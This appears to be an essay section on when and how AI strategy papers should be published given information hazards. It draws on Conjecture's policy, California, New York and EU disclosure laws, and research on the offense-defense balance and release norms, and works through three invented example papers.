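Conjecture, a London AI company, published its internal policy on information hazards in July 2022. Staff had to label every project secret, private or public. They could discuss secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. They took doubtful cases to the project's leader or a coordinator. The policy was aimed at information that could bring AGI sooner. This might include non-technical work such as the memo on the nine-month lead, since a government frightened by it could speed up its AI programme.

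Outsiders can't see Conjecture's labels, so they can't tell whether it still applies the policy in 2026, or how strictly. The policy has not stopped Conjecture's leaders from writing publicly about strategy. In October 2024, chief executive Connor Leahy and four co-authors published *The Compendium*, a long argument that the race to superintelligence could end in human extinction.

### What the law makes developers publish

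The main disclosure laws apply to the developers of the most powerful models. Disclosure laws affect strategy papers indirectly, because they determine some of what an analyst outside those companies can know.

| Law | What developers must make public | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A framework for managing catastrophic risk; a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessment | Regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company; reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
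| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Information about safety protocols, on much the same lines as in California | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation on request; for the most powerful models, reports of serious incidents |

In Europe, companies that signed a voluntary code of practice send regulators their safety frameworks and detailed reports on models. They publish shortened versions where needed to deal with the risks.

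These laws are much more useful for comparing companies' safety promises than for estimating a lead. None specifically requires a company to publish how capable its unreleased models are or how much AI speeds up its research. California's officials receive some information about models used internally, but the public does not. California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers single incidents, such as one in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, so a company can comply fully without considering whether its progress is driving a rival government to race.

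California lets developers cut passages from published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose, and keep the full version for five years. A strategy author who publishes a shortened paper could do the same. Readers would know that something was missing, and someone could check the decision later, but a note about a dangerous omission might also make a rival curious.

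### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the fullest test of whether a publication would reduce misuse. The test compares how much the publication would help people who want to do harm with how much it would help people who want to prevent it.

The test's first two questions are whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, and whether they could understand and use it. The same two questions apply to defenders. The remaining questions are how many more people would look for a defence after publication, whether an effective defence is possible, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

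How much publication helps defenders differs greatly between fields. When a researcher finds a flaw in software, the maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet, so publishing after a short delay usually helps defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple remedy except giving up master keys, and owners would have had to change locks all over the world by hand. Publishing methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still, since a centrifuge design helps a state build a bomb without helping anyone defend against one.

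Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws. People can use AI to exploit social habits that a software update can't fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A great power's planning staff is probably too capable to be in that zone for most strategic arguments. A middle-sized state with a strong AI company and few analysts might be in it, and so might a company head with no planning staff.

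The test needs some changes before it fits strategy papers. It covers deliberate misuse but leaves out structural risks such as military instability, which are the main worry about a paper on AI races. An appendix suggests how to extend the test to people who cause harm through negligence or because they put other goals first. A government that cuts its safety testing short fits that description better than it fits the word "attacker". The same government might act as a defender if the paper persuades it to negotiate, so an author has to compare the actions readers might take instead of sorting readers into attackers and defenders.

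Shevlane and Dafoe's test also leaves out every benefit unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public control over research. They say a paper can fail the test and still be worth publishing. Anyone applying it to a strategy paper would have to separately weigh the public's claim to see the argument.

### What to release, when, to whom and how loudly

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, separate what researchers release, when and to whom, whereas debates about publication often treat it as a choice between releasing everything and releasing nothing. They point out that AI researchers already make choices about release, often for practical or commercial reasons. Many papers appear without the code or data needed to repeat the work, and laboratories promote only some of their results to the press.

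*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. Of these, 84% thought that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. A strategy paper consists almost entirely of high-level description, so an author who followed this norm would hold back almost nothing. It is easier to apply another norm from the survey, in which 59% of the researchers wanted institutions to seriously discuss the ethics of work that has some chance of causing harm before publishing it.

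*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives a longer list of options for timing. Authors can set a release date, review the decision at regular intervals, such as every two months, or wait for an event, such as someone else publishing the same result. They can also release the work in stages. A strategist might publish a method for estimating leads a year before any estimates, or publish the estimates first if the method is what a rival lacks.

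Distribution can range from public access to sharing within a trusted group. Authors can also consider requests one at a time, which allows access for readers they don't already know, but somebody has to check who is asking. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention that researchers were vetting requests for AI models through improvised web searches, a method prone to error.

Whether to promote a strategy paper deserves a separate decision from whether to publish it, because a press conference can create an attention hazard even if everything said there is already on the institute's website. Keeping quiet can also delay defences. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's example, publicity about voice cloning might give criminals ideas, but telephone companies may not build defences until the public is worried.

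Where a paper is published matters too. When MIRI announced its new strategy, one reader asked why it published its main views on an internet forum instead of in journals or newspapers. Another replied that journals take 10 to 100 times as long as the press, and that forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. A third warned that mistakes in unreviewed posts reach them too. An author who posts a draft on a specialist forum for comment should therefore assume that officials may read it before anyone has corrected it.

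Splitting a paper up may not remove the danger. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a composition problem, in which two publications that are harmless separately become dangerous together. If one institute publishes a method for estimating a decisive lead but no data, and another publishes each country's computing power, any reader can apply the method to those figures.

### Five questions to ask about one text

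An author can turn these rules and tests into questions about a single paper.

1. **Who could act on it, and how?** The author should name a reader and an action. "A rival might misuse this" is too vague to check, but "the government in second place might attack a data centre" can be discussed.
2. **Who already knows?** This includes what the reader's own staff would soon work out.
3. **Which decision could it inform, and by when?** The answer sets the latest useful date and may show that only a few people need the paper.
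4. **What can be left out?** A passage should go if it helps a dangerous reader more than it helps the people making the decision.
5. **Who else should judge?** Because of the unilateralist's curse, the author shouldn't decide alone.

On the second question, many authors tell themselves that someone else will publish the idea soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would not let them count this as a reason to publish, because if every author reasoned that way, everything would be published. They recommend asking which decision the author would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule when the other publication is only a guess, but holding back prevents very little if a colleague has already scheduled the same argument for next week.

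The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends that panels of outside experts and networks of peers review risky work. It suggests that reviewers imagine themselves in different social positions. For a strategy paper, they could imagine reading it as officials of a rival government, or as people in a country that has no advanced AI but would share the consequences. It also proposes keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky. For strategy papers, a private record could show years later how many of the withheld ideas had become public anyway and whether anyone had misused them.

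Here is how the questions might apply to three invented texts.

| Question | Memo on the nine-month lead | Proposal for verifying a treaty | Forecast of arrival dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act on it? | Governments and companies near the front | Negotiators and inspectors; a state that plans to cheat | Legislators, investors, companies and many others |
| Who already knows? | Many know that leads matter; few have an estimate | Specialists know parts of it | Similar forecasts are public |
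| Which decision, and by when? | Whether to race or negotiate, before talks begin | The terms of a treaty, well before the final round | Many decisions, with no single deadline |
| What can be left out? | The figure and parts of the method | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet | Technical reasons and confidential data |
| Who else should judge? | A former negotiator; an analyst from another country | An arms inspector; a computer security specialist | A forecaster who expects a very different date |

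### The memo on a decisive lead

The memo's conclusion is its most dangerous part, so cutting details can't make the memo safe. A rival would learn nearly as much from a summary stating that "a lead of less than a year could be decisive" as from the figure itself. The memo also does badly on Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because the best defence against a race is an agreement, which needs both governments and may take years, whereas either government can speed up alone within weeks.

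The institute should therefore show the estimate to a few reviewers first. If they find it sound, the institute can brief the officials preparing for talks and the legislators who oversee them. It should also set a date to reconsider wider publication, which might become useful once negotiations start. If the reviewers conclude that nobody can estimate the decisive lead to within several years, the institute could publish that conclusion instead, which would discourage governments from gambling on a particular number.

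Ideally the institute would decide who will see the result before it knows the result. An estimate of five years would probably calm both governments, which is a reason to publish it widely. But if rivals know that the institute is studying the question and publishes only reassuring answers, they will take its silence to mean that the decisive lead is short. The institute can avoid this by not announcing the study, or by promising to brief the same people whatever it finds.

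### A proposal for verifying a treaty

A proposal for checking that states obey a limit on AI training should usually be published in full. Both sides have to trust the inspection method, and they can hardly trust one they haven't examined. Governments without large technical staffs would be unlikely to invent it themselves. But a state with the resources to cheat on a large scale probably has engineers who could find the method's weaknesses unaided, so it gains less from reading about them.

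The exception is a specific weakness that nobody has fixed, such as a way to make a large data centre look idle. Computer security offers a good model, in which whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can repair it, gives them a fixed period to do so and then publishes. The period might have to be longer than the few weeks common for software, because inspectors may need new equipment. If no repair is possible, the negotiators need to know that before they rely on the method, and a private briefing may be enough.

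The proposal should be published early, since experts in several countries need time to criticise it before officials can adopt it. It needs little publicity at first, because a press campaign could lead people to associate it with one government or party before the other side's specialists have read it.

### A forecast of arrival dates

Another forecast of when transformative AI will arrive adds little danger if it uses public evidence, because readers can already find dozens. It would also lose much of its value if delayed, because forecasts go out of date quickly. The author should normally publish at once and give the whole range of likely dates.

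Most of the remaining risk comes from how the paper is promoted. "AI could arrive in 2028" makes a better headline than a range of forty years, and an official who remembers only the year may conclude that there is no time for a treaty. The author can put the range in the title and summary, and avoid naming a single year in interviews. The paper will then get less attention, including from officials who ought to be preparing.

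A forecast that relies on confidential results from an AI company is more like the memo, because competitors could learn from it how close that company is to automating its research. Even publishing only the probabilities, without the technical reasons, may reveal something if readers know where the author works. For example, an unexpectedly early date from a researcher at a leading company would hint that the company is further along than outsiders thought.

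### What each form of release costs

Each form of release costs something, including the cautious ones.

| Form of release | Main costs |
|---|---|
| Full publication | Nobody can withdraw it; dangerous readers get everything |
| Delay with a fixed review date | The paper may miss its decision or become dated; the author may lose the freedom to publish |
| Limited circulation | Outsiders can't correct it; the chosen readers gain influence over everyone else; copies may leak |
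| Public summary | Readers can't check the reasoning; the conclusion may be the dangerous part; the gaps attract attention |

Whittlestone and Ovadya add that if many authors restrict what they release, control over AI shifts towards the few groups that see everything. A single author may hardly notice this effect. They suggest that outside institutions with settled procedures could reduce the problem by making it harder for laboratories to use the danger of misuse as an excuse for withholding useful results.

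The best choice among full publication, a summary and limited circulation depends on how much harm full publication would do compared with the good. Suppose full publication would do 10 units of good, a summary would keep 70% of the good and 40% of the harm, and limited circulation would keep 40% of the good and 5% of the harm. These numbers are invented to show how the best choice changes with the amount of harm.

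| Harm from full publication | Best choice | Example | Net value of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 units | Full publication | 2 units of harm | 8 |
| 5 to 8.6 units | Public summary | 7 units of harm | 4.2 |
| 8.6 to 80 units | Limited circulation | 20 units of harm | 3 |
| Above 80 units | No release | 100 units of harm | 0 |

On these figures, limited circulation is the best choice for a wide range of dangerous papers, but only if readers keep them secret. If leaks raise limited circulation's share of the harm from 5% to 20%, the summary becomes the best choice up to 15 units of harm, limited circulation is best only between 15 and 20, and releasing nothing is best above 20. Before circulating a paper privately, an author should ask how readers will store it and whether they will give it to an AI assistant. The table also assumes that the author can write a useful summary,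 which is much easier for the treaty proposal than for the memo.

An author can combine a delay with any of these forms. The delay preserves option value only if the author expects to learn something by the review date and writes down what that is. The author should also set a default in advance for what happens if nothing changes. Otherwise any remaining doubt can justify another postponement, and a six-month delay may last for years. For the treaty proposal, a sensible default is to publish on the review date unless a reviewer names a specific danger. For the memo, a sensible default is to keep it private and set another review date, but have someone new make the next decision, because whoever first withheld it may be reluctant to admit that the danger has passed.
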